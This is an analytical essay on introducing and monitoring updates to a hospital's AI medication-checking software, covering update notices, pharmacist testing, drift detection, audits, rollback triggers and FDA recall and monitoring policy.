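Studies of professionals have mainly examined what they want to know about an AI system, rather than how to tell them about an update. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviewees wanted specific warnings about limits and misuse, written in plain language and shown in the software they already used, with optional further detail. They also wanted performance figures more meaningful to clinicians than AUC.

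These are sensible requests, but interviews are evidence of what people prefer, and the grid experiment found that people can be just as satisfied with the less useful explanation. The hospital can follow the clinicians' advice on language and layout, but it should choose the content by testing what helps pharmacists catch errors.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for situations in which users cannot understand why the same input gives a different output after an update. They argue that users who are told nothing keep relying on outdated experience, while reporting every change makes the important ones hard to notice. They propose a short on-screen message, a summary one click away, and a full record for managers and auditors.

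The proposal's example is an invented system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site or transfer the patient to a specialist centre. After an update, it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The sample message says that recommendations for patients over 75 "may differ from previous behaviour". A doctor with only a few minutes cannot do much with that, because the direction of the change is left to the summary. "Now recommends transfer more often for patients over 75" would give the direction and take no longer to read.

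In the same example, a junior doctor who has not heard about the update wrongly keeps a patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. Ferrario and Hatherley want hospitals to be able to show afterwards that the relevant staff received and acknowledged the notice. Such a record is useful, but clicking "acknowledge" does not show that anyone understood the message. A short test is better evidence of understanding. The maker could also point to the click to shift blame onto the doctor.

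### Silent, announced and optional updates

The table compares four ways of introducing version 2. The totals assume that pharmacists catch a tenth of the 30 new errors if they do not know about them and half if they do.

| Kind of update | What pharmacists know | Serious errors caught per week |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 172 |
| Announced as "more accurate" | The software's catch rate rose from 80% to 84% | 172, or fewer if they relax |
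| Announced with the new errors named | Which errors they now have to find themselves | 184 |
| Optional for each pharmacist, with the full notice | The same, but half of them stay with version 1 | 182 |

The announcement in the second row is accurate, but it could do more harm than no announcement, because it gives pharmacists a reason to check less and does not mention the errors they now have to catch.

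The hospital cannot rely on the model supplier's release notes to write a better notice for its users. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine companies they scored publish such notes, but mostly to record new models and prices. Only two of the nine marked changes that affected safety. A new release does not always get a new name, either. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months. Even a thorough note would describe only the model, so the hospital could not learn from it which prescriptions the checker now gets wrong.

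Optional updates are popular with users who dislike sudden changes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of major chatbot releases and recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. In the Civil War study, some users liked being able to use both models.

Letting each pharmacist choose a version would cause problems. Two colleagues using different versions on the same shift would have to look for different errors, and anyone who took over a half-finished prescription would need to know which version had checked it. Individuals are also badly placed to choose, since people in the grid experiment often kept the worse agent. The hospital should choose instead, because it has the test results. The hospital also needs the maker to keep version 1 available long enough to train everyone before the change.

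### The notice for version 2

The clinical safety officer, who signs for each version, should write or at least edit the notice telling users what changed, because the maker has a commercial reason to begin with the improvements.

Suppose the comparison of the two versions shows that 18 of the 30 new errors involve two similar medicines, nine involve slow-release tablets, and three have no obvious pattern. The notice could read:

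| Medication checker: change to version 2 on Monday 1 March | |
|---|---|
| What it now misses | Two anti-inflammatory painkillers for the same patient, such as ibuprofen and naproxen (about 18 a week). Slow-release tablets prescribed as often as ordinary ones (about 9 a week). Version 1 flagged these errors. |
| What you need to do | When you see an anti-inflammatory painkiller or a slow-release tablet without a flag, read the patient's full list of medicines and check how often each dose is due. |
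| What it now catches | 38 of the 40 serious errors a week that version 1 missed, mainly doses too high for the patient's weight. |
| What stays the same | About five in six flags are still false alarms. You can still overrule any flag or switch the checker off. |
| Automatic releases | Off until further notice. A pharmacist releases every prescription. |
| Questions, or an error it should have flagged | Call the clinical safety officer, day or night. |

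The notice lists the new errors first because a busy pharmacist may read only the top of the page. It leaves out the three errors without a pattern, since mentioning "some other errors" would give pharmacists nothing to look for. If pharmacists missed those three, they would have to catch 15 of the 27 errors the notice describes, or 56%, to catch half of all 30.

Naming the medicines also keeps the extra work manageable. If the instruction applies to 900 unflagged prescriptions a week and takes 30 seconds each time, it adds seven and a half hours. The extra checks prevent 12 more errors than before, or one for every 38 minutes of added work. Telling pharmacists to "take extra care with unflagged prescriptions" would add 75 hours if they spent another 30 seconds on each one, but they would more likely ignore the instruction.

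A law firm could use the same format. If a research tool stopped finding older tribunal decisions after an update, the firm would begin the notice with that and tell lawyers where else to search, before mentioning that the tool now writes better summaries.

### Practice cases and a test before access

Next, the pharmacists should see a few cases where the versions disagree. The grid experiment suggests choosing cases that make the difference obvious. Five would be enough here: two pairs of similar painkillers, one slow-release tablet, and two overdoses that version 1 missed and version 2 flags. Pharmacists should see both failures and successes, because seeing only failures might lead them to dismiss version 2's correct flags, and seeing only successes would repeat the maker's demonstration.

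Showing users the example with the largest difference can also mislead them, because an update might be much better on one rare prescription and slightly worse on hundreds of common ones. The officer should therefore choose typical examples from the most frequent groups and say how often each occurs.

The test could use 12 prescriptions without flags, eight with a new error and four correct. Without the correct ones, a pharmacist could pass by objecting to everything. If the proportions are the same as before, about 180 of the hospital's 1,200 past errors are new ones, enough to give all 15 pharmacists different cases. Reading the notice, studying the five examples and taking the test might take 20 minutes per pharmacist, or five hours for the whole team.

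The results are better evidence about the notice than about any one pharmacist. A pharmacist who catches half of the new errors on average has a 36% chance of finding three or fewer out of eight, so a strict pass mark would fail many competent people. It is better to show pharmacists what they missed and let them try again with fresh cases. If pharmacists across the team find 60 of the 120 new errors, the plausible range for their detection rate is 41% to 59%. That whole range is above the 37% they need for version 2 to do as well as version 1, although the rate may be lower on a busy shift.

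The hospital can also test whether its notice works. Seven of the pharmacists, chosen at random, could take the test before and after reading the notice. If they found six of 56 errors before and half of them afterwards, the notice would clearly be worthwhile. If they had already found half before reading it, the feared drop to a tenth was too pessimistic an estimate, and future notices could be shorter. This small trial would also begin to provide evidence about professionals, which the studies of lay people lack.

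Pharmacists should generally pass the test before using version 2, but there should be an exception for a locum who arrives for a night shift without having taken it. Locking the locum out would be more dangerous than allowing access, because version 2 is better than no checker, even if nobody has explained the changes. The system could show the first two rows of the notice at login and ask the locum to take the test before the next shift.

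### A period of closer checking

Pharmacists may do well on a test but return to old habits within a week. For the first six weeks, a second pharmacist could reread the 900 prescriptions a week that the notice covers. At 30 seconds each, this would take another seven and a half hours a week. If the first pharmacist catches 15 of the 30 new errors each week and the second catches half of the rest, seven or eight fewer would reach patients. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because the second pharmacist would miss some of the same errors as the first.

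The hospital can use planted errors to decide when to stop the second reading. If it plants ten errors of the new kinds each week, it will have planted 60 after six weeks. If pharmacists catch 30 of them on first reading, the plausible range for their catch rate is 37% to 63%, just enough to show that they no longer do worse with version 2 than with version 1. If they catch only 15, the second reading should continue and the officer should rewrite the notice.

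The message on the screen should disappear after the same period. People soon stop reading a warning that is always there, and the next one will need the space.

### Which changes need a notice

A maker may edit prompts or filters every few weeks, and a notice for each edit would soon go unread. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The maker keeps a set of measurements, m, such as accuracy and the share of false alarms. It compares their values after each update, at time tᵢ, with those at the start, t₀, and informs users if the difference is larger than a fixed amount:

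Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

In the simplest version, Δ is the sum of the changes in all the measurements, ignoring whether each went up or down.

The result depends entirely on what the maker measures. Suppose it tracks only the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and sets ε at five percentage points. Version 2 raises the catch rate by four points and leaves false alarms unchanged, so pharmacists would not be told. Yet the two versions disagree on 68 of the 200 serious errors, or 34%. The maker should therefore also track the share of individual decisions that changed, and measure it separately for dangerous medicines.

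Each update should also be compared with the last version that pharmacists were told about, rather than with the first version. If the first version remains the baseline, then once the difference exceeds the threshold, every later update could trigger another notice even if it changed nothing further. With the newer baseline, small changes would still add up until they became worth reporting.

Users need a notice when a model is changed to reflect new medical knowledge. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* discusses removing or correcting the influence of particular data on a trained model, for instance because doctors have redefined types of heart failure. It recommends giving clinicians clear documentation of what changed and why. A doctor who still uses the old definition and isn't told the reason for the change could mistake a correct output for an error.

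Changes below the threshold need only a log entry. Abraham and Bucknall would have suppliers log every change to prompts, filters, data sources and similar parts within a fixed period. Pharmacists do not need to read that log, but the safety officer does, because several small changes can together cause a problem that none would have caused alone.

### How often to change versions

Every notice takes time, and pharmacists need some weeks to adjust. Suppose that, after the notice and the test, their catch rate on the 30 new errors rises steadily from a tenth to half over six weeks. The weekly total of errors prevented rises from 172 to 184 and averages 178, two fewer than with version 1, so 12 more errors reach patients over the six weeks. After that, version 2 prevents four more errors a week than version 1, so it makes up the loss in another three weeks. It has to stay in use for more than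 nine weeks to prevent more errors overall than version 1 would have.

If pharmacists were not told about the same update, they might take six months to reach the same catch rate, since they would have to discover the new errors one at a time. Over those 26 weeks, 52 more errors would reach patients than with version 1, and the next update might arrive just as the pharmacists had learned to work with this one. With the notice, 68 fewer errors would reach patients over the same period than with version 1. These figures depend on invented learning speeds, but an update that introduces new errors always takes some time to become a net improvement, and it takes longer if nobody explains the changes.

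Two updates a year would give pharmacists enough time to learn each version. Each update would take about 50 hours of training and second readings, so two would take about 100 hours, roughly as long as one week of the pharmacy's ordinary checking. Monthly updates would take 600 hours a year, and pharmacists would still be learning one version when the next arrived. A pharmacist who uses five AI products could also receive 60 notices a year if each product changed monthly, compared with ten if each changed twice a year.

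The maker can collect small improvements and explain them in a single notice on each of the year's two update dates. An urgent safety fix needs its own short notice, because a hurried fix can introduce errors as easily as a planned update can. If a supplier retires its model between those dates, the hospital should count the replacement as one of the two updates and postpone the next optional one.

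## Watching the system in use and withdrawing a bad version

All the tests so far took place before version 2 went live or in its first few weeks. Some faults appear only later, and the hospital's patients, doctors and equipment keep changing. So the pharmacy has to keep measuring how well the checker works for as long as it is in use, and be able to withdraw a version within hours.

### What to measure

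The faulty version described earlier, which misreads kidney results, is a good test of any set of measures. It flags 120 of the 200 serious errors each week instead of 160, so the number it misses doubles from 40 to 80. The table shows what the pharmacy would see.

| Measure | Normal week with version 1 | Week with the kidney fault | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: prescriptions with a recent kidney result | 60% | 60% | The data look normal while the software misreads them |
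| Outputs: flags raised | 1,000 | 960 | The total can stay level while the flags move to the wrong prescriptions |
| Override rate: flags that pharmacists dismiss | 84% | 87.5% | Pharmacists may dismiss correct flags by habit |
| Review time per unflagged prescription | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | A screen left open during a phone call counts as careful reading |
| Serious errors in an audit of 500 unflagged prescriptions | About 2 | About 4 | Chance alone often produces a difference this large |
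| Hospital admissions caused by missed errors | 1 | 2 | They are rare, come late and are hard to trace to a prescription |

The number of flags is the easiest figure to collect, but it would not reveal this fault. Chance alone moves it between about 940 and 1,060 a week, so a week with 960 flags would look normal. The number of flags that lead to a correction is much more useful, because it normally lies between about 135 and 185 and the fault would lower it to 120. A manager who added up every pharmacist's corrections could see the drop within a week.

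The same count would not have revealed the problem with version 2, which introduces 30 new errors but flags 168 serious errors and so produces more corrections than version 1. The count can also fall because doctors are prescribing more carefully, so a low count is a reason to rerun the hospital's past errors before concluding that the software is at fault.

Admissions matter most to patients, but they are too slow to use as a warning. Even if the hospital traced every admission to its cause, it would need about nine weeks to tell a rate of two a week from one a week. Admissions also leave out lesser harms. In comments to the FDA reported by MedTech Dive, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about a changed care plan, which rarely appear in the usual figures. A pharmacy could at least record how many patients waited for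 a correct medicine because of a false alarm.

### How a working checker spoils its own figures

When an alert works, staff often prevent the event it predicted. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Anyone who later compares alerts with diagnoses will count that alert as a false alarm.

The pharmacy would have the same problem if it judged the checker by harm to patients. Pharmacists correct all 160 errors that version 1 flags, so none of the 1,000 flagged prescriptions sends anyone to hospital. Among the 9,000 unflagged ones, 20 errors get through and cause one admission a week, so flagged prescriptions look safer than unflagged ones. If the maker retrained the checker on these outcomes, the checker could start treating tenfold overdoses as harmless and stop flagging them.

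Counting the errors that staff find avoids this problem, but it makes the checker look better when pharmacists miss more errors. The checker and the pharmacists together find 180 errors a week, of which version 1 flagged 160, or 89%. If pharmacists became less careful and found only a fifth of the unflagged errors, the total would fall to 168 and the checker's apparent catch rate would rise to 95%.

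The two problems can hide each other. If the checker had the kidney fault and the pharmacists had also relaxed, the pharmacy would find 136 errors, and the checker would have flagged 120 of them. The apparent catch rate would be 88%, almost the same as before, even though errors reaching patients had risen from 20 a week to 64.

The remedy is to judge prescriptions as the doctor wrote them, and to include some that neither the checker nor a pharmacist questioned. The monthly practice days also help, because pharmacists decide before they see any flags and so find errors without being prompted by the checker. The share of these errors that the checker also flagged still slightly overstates how well it detects errors, since people and software tend to miss the same difficult cases.

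### Auditing the unflagged prescriptions

Suppose an expert rereads a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged prescriptions each week. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If the 9,000 contain 40 missed errors, the expert will find about two in an average week. If the number of missed errors doubles, the expert will find about four.

One week's result is weak evidence of whether the error rate has doubled. By chance, almost one normal week in five has four or more errors, and almost one week in five after a doubling has two or fewer. Over four weeks, the expected total is nine errors normally and 18 after a doubling. If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 15, it has a 78% chance of detecting the doubling and a 4% chance of a false alarm, but by then 80 additional errors have reached patients.

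Auditing 2,000 prescriptions a week would give the same evidence in one week, but it would take 100 hours, nearly as long as the pharmacy's ordinary checking. Choosing the 500 from the riskiest quarter of the unflagged prescriptions takes less time. If that quarter contains 30 of the 40 missed errors, the expert finds about seven a week, and two weeks are usually enough to detect a doubling. But an update may introduce errors among the prescriptions that seemed safe, so at least 100 of the 500 should still come from the other three quarters.

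Software could also do some of the reading. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks in an August 2026 discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could run part of the monitoring. An automated reviewer that read all 9,000 prescriptions and recognised only a quarter of the missed errors would find ten a week. If the number of missed errors doubled, it would find 20, enough to raise an alarm within a week. A pharmacist would have to confirm its findings. The hospital should also avoid updating the reviewer and the checker at the same time, because it could not tell which update had changed the count.

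### Catching a change that nobody announced

A fixed set of test cases detects changes in the software itself much faster. The alarm on the 200 daily test prescriptions would probably go off on the first day after a large change. If an unannounced change altered only 2% of results, the alarm would have a 28% chance of going off on any one day and about a 90% chance of going off within a week.

Innolitics has recommended such nightly reruns since 2024, when it asked the FDA whether they would be enough to show that a cloud supplier had not changed a model. They are good evidence, but only about the kinds of cases tested. The hospital should also run its own test cases, because the maker's would not reveal a local fault such as a broken feed of kidney results.

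The hospital should also send the checker an obvious tenfold overdose every hour, for an invented patient. A missing flag would show that the checker had stopped working.

The daily test also helps to find the cause of a problem. If its results change, somebody has altered the software or its settings. If they stay the same while the audits get worse, the cause is more likely to be a change in the patients, the doctors' prescribing or the incoming data.

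### Unchanged software in changed surroundings

A fixed test would have missed one of the clearest cases of drift. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a hospital upgraded the image processing on its mammography equipment. This changed the sharpness of the images by an amount people could hardly see. The AI software had not changed, but it began to recall about four times as many women for further tests. Resetting its threshold brought the rate back to normal.

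Running the software every night on images stored before the upgrade would have given the same results each time, so it would not have revealed the problem. A screening service could have seen the problem within days from the sudden rise in the share of women the software flagged for recall. The study was retrospective, so the extra recall recommendations did not affect patients.

Such upgrades are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. Each of the seven models ran between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard radiation dose, while others used up to 150%. Most clinics would not learn about a change from their AI supplier, because the supplier did not make it. Each image file records the workstation's software version, so a clinic could hold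 back the AI's results whenever the version is new, until someone has checked the threshold.

A hospital's mix of patients can change as suddenly as its equipment. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic, a supplier of patient-record software. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital, and the alert was going off for too many patients who did not have sepsis. The extra alerts made this drift easy to notice. If the software had instead started missing more cases, it would have produced fewer alerts, which busy staff might have welcomed.

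User complaints can reveal problems before planned measurements do. When changes made the programming assistant Claude Code worse in spring 2026, users complained before Anthropic could reproduce the problems in its own tests. The pharmacy should count complaints by version, because five reports of missed overdoses in a week are easier to interpret than one.

### What recalls can and cannot tell a hospital

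A recall in the United States can mean either correcting a device where it is or taking it back. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still unresolved.

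These numbers leave out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls. A maker that quietly fixes a bad version with the next one may never appear in the database, so a product with no recalls may still have had faults.

Recalls also come late for a product that changes twice a year. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. By then, the medication checker would have had two updates. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching entry in either the FDA's database of problem reports or safety notices from 18 European countries.

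Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reports of problems in how people used them, compared with 3.6% of the others. This fits the view that a hospital has to watch how its staff use software as well as the software itself. However, the analysis counted reports from any time up to August 2024, so some may have followed a recall instead of leading to it.

In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association complained that the agency's reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. It suggested adding a category for a mismatch between the training data and the patients a device now serves. A field for the version number would be at least as useful.

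### Withdrawing a version

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, or to work without the system. The hospital should fix the triggers beforehand, because people who have spent weeks introducing a version will be slow to admit that it is bad. For version 1, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | First step | Who may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| The hourly test overdose raises no flag | Show "checker not working" on every screen | The system itself, or any pharmacist |
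| Ten or more of the 200 daily test results change | Stop automatic releases and call the maker | The duty pharmacist |
| Fewer than 135 corrected flags in a week | Rerun the 1,200 past errors within a day | The clinical safety officer |
| 15 or more errors in four weeks of audits | Withdraw the version unless there is clear evidence of another cause | The clinical safety officer |
| A missed error causes death or serious harm | Stop automatic releases and search for similar prescriptions the same day | Any pharmacist |

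The limits have to change with the version. Version 2 flags more errors, so its lower limit for corrected flags would be about 143.

Any pharmacist should be able to stop the checker, but only the safety officer should restart it. If someone stops it unnecessarily, 40 more errors a week reach patients than with version 1, or about six a day. This is tolerable for a night but not for a month, so whoever stops the checker has to call the officer at once.

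Switching off a bad version can also do more harm than leaving it on. If pharmacists find half of the errors that it misses, a version that flags only 80 of the 200 serious errors does as well as having no checker. If they have become less careful and find only a fifth, the version has to flag 125 to do as well. The version with the kidney fault flags 120, so whether to switch it off depends on how carefully the pharmacists are checking. The hospital can avoid this choice if it can return to an earlier version.

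To keep that earlier version ready for a rollback, the pharmacy should run it on a few hundred prescriptions each month and confirm that it can still read current records and the latest drug-interaction table. Once the supplier retires the underlying model, the earlier version can no longer run, and the hospital has to use a second model that it has already tested, use a simple rule-based dose check, or go without a replacement. The maker should therefore tell its customers the last date on which they can roll back.

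Returning to version 1 is also an update, and pharmacists need a notice about it. Version 1 misses 38 errors a week that version 2 catches, mainly doses too high for the patient's weight. After months with version 2, pharmacists may have stopped looking for these errors. If they found only a tenth of them, they and version 1 would catch about 165 errors a week instead of the 180 they used to catch, and 35 would reach patients. The hospital can write this notice before it installs version 2, because the pre-release test shows where the two versions differ.

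Staff must also be able to work without any version of the checker. The monthly practice days maintain their skill, but the pharmacy also needs enough staff hours. If a manager has cut the roster because the checker seemed reliable, there may be nobody to do the extra reading when it fails.

Finally, somebody has to go back to the prescriptions that pharmacists signed while the bad version was running. If the kidney fault lasted four weeks, the pharmacy would have handled 40,000 prescriptions. Rerunning version 1 on them would flag 160 serious errors that the faulty version had missed. Pharmacists would already have corrected half of these, leaving 80 patients to trace, starting with those still taking the medicine. Reading the 160 prescriptions would take about eight hours, plus time for extra false alarms, compared with 2,000 hours to reread all 40,000.

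This works only if the hospital has stored the version number with each prescription. If an update caused the fault, the search starts on the day the update was installed. Drift has no such date, so the hospital has to search back to the last audit with a normal result. A law firm that withdrew a faulty research tool would search its filed documents the same way, starting with undecided cases.

### The trade the FDA is considering

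The FDA's discussion paper lists several kinds of monitoring that might make up for greater uncertainty at approval. These include rerunning the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and looking for drift, according to Arnold & Porter.

Innolitics argues most forcefully for the trade. A study before approval measures one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and the maker has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The consultancy would gain from an easier route, but its argument fits the trials in Nairobi and Sweden, whose results arrived after newer models or versions had appeared.

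Innolitics also expects any serious manufacturer to monitor its product anyway. The industry's comments give some reason to doubt this. According to MedTech Dive, in replies to an earlier FDA request, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may not need monitoring after release, and AdvaMed, another trade group, warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements. The mammography software and the sepsis alert were not learning from new cases when they went wrong, so the fact that a model is locked is a poor reason to stop monitoring it.

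The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence is collected. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged the FDA in 2026 to be far more cautious about using "real-world" evidence in place of higher-quality studies. It was commenting on device makers' fees, not on the generative AI paper, but the objection applies to both.

A notice in the Federal Register (2019) announced FDA guidance that allowed more uncertainty at approval for breakthrough devices and devices that serve few patients, balanced by later controls. The Center for Science in the Public Interest had asked the agency to withdraw the draft or restrict it to breakthrough devices, fearing that it would lower standards the Center considered already too low. According to the National Law Review, if later data cast doubt on a device, the FDA could convene outside advisers and then decide what to do, which might include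 requiring withdrawal. A process like that could easily take longer than a version of the checker stays in use.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement, in which clearance lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data in time. The maker would then have to show that the product works, instead of the FDA having to show that it does not. They rely partly on a finding that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren and colleagues found a much smaller and less certain difference. Using a model, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one.

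Whether the trade is a good one depends on how quickly monitoring can detect a failure. Monitoring can quickly detect failures in the checker's flags, because errors are frequent enough to count and pharmacists still read every prescription. For automatic releases, the hospital's limit allows only 0.6 serious errors a week among 600 releases. Even if somebody reread all 600 every week, which would defeat the purpose of automatic release, it would take about 15 weeks to tell 1.2 errors a week from 0.6. When errors are this rare, monitoring cannot replace evidence gathered before a version goes into use.

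The harm also depends on how many hospitals install the faulty version at once. If 100 similar hospitals installed it on the same day, 2,000 additional errors would reach patients in the first week. If ten installed it first and each audited 500 unflagged prescriptions, they would expect to find 22 missed errors in total in a normal week and 44 with the fault. They would almost certainly detect the problem within that week, after about 200 additional errors had reached patients. The FDA could reasonably require this kind of staged release as a condition of accepting more uncertainty.

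Covington expects a formal policy to take several months or years. It notes that the FDA began approving change control plans in 2020, long before it had guidance on them. The trade may likewise appear first in decisions about individual products.

### Who pays for the monitoring

MedTech Dive reports that the discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and payers. Hospitals mostly agree. The AHA holds that vendors must be accountable for whether the tools they sell remain sound, and the American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring. The AHA would even accept some form of arrangement that lets a manufacturer with a detailed monitoring plan cover more uses with fewer applications.

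The hospitals' strongest argument is that monitoring takes too much staff time. Auditing 500 prescriptions a week for one product takes 1,300 hours a year. The AHA says that some rural hospitals lack the staff for this and that many such providers have not adopted AI tools as a result. CTA, a technology trade association, acknowledges that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools after installation, or how.

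Pooling audits across hospitals would considerably reduce each one's work. If 100 hospitals using the same version each audited 50 unflagged prescriptions a week, the combined sample would be as large as in the staged release and would detect a doubling just as quickly. Each hospital would spend two and a half hours a week instead of 25. Only the maker is in contact with all of them, so it is the obvious one to organise the audits and pay for them, probably through the price of the product.

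A maker has little incentive to look for faults in its own product. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves" for updates about their devices. To limit this conflict of interest, the maker could pay into a fund that hospitals use to hire auditors. Every hospital should see the pooled results at the same time as the maker.

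Pharmacies have to do some of the monitoring themselves, whoever pays for it. The maker cannot see that pharmacists have started spending ten seconds on each prescription, or that a local laboratory has changed its units. A pooled average would also hide a fault that affects only one hospital, so each pharmacy should still count its own corrected flags and run its own daily test. A computer can do both at almost no cost.
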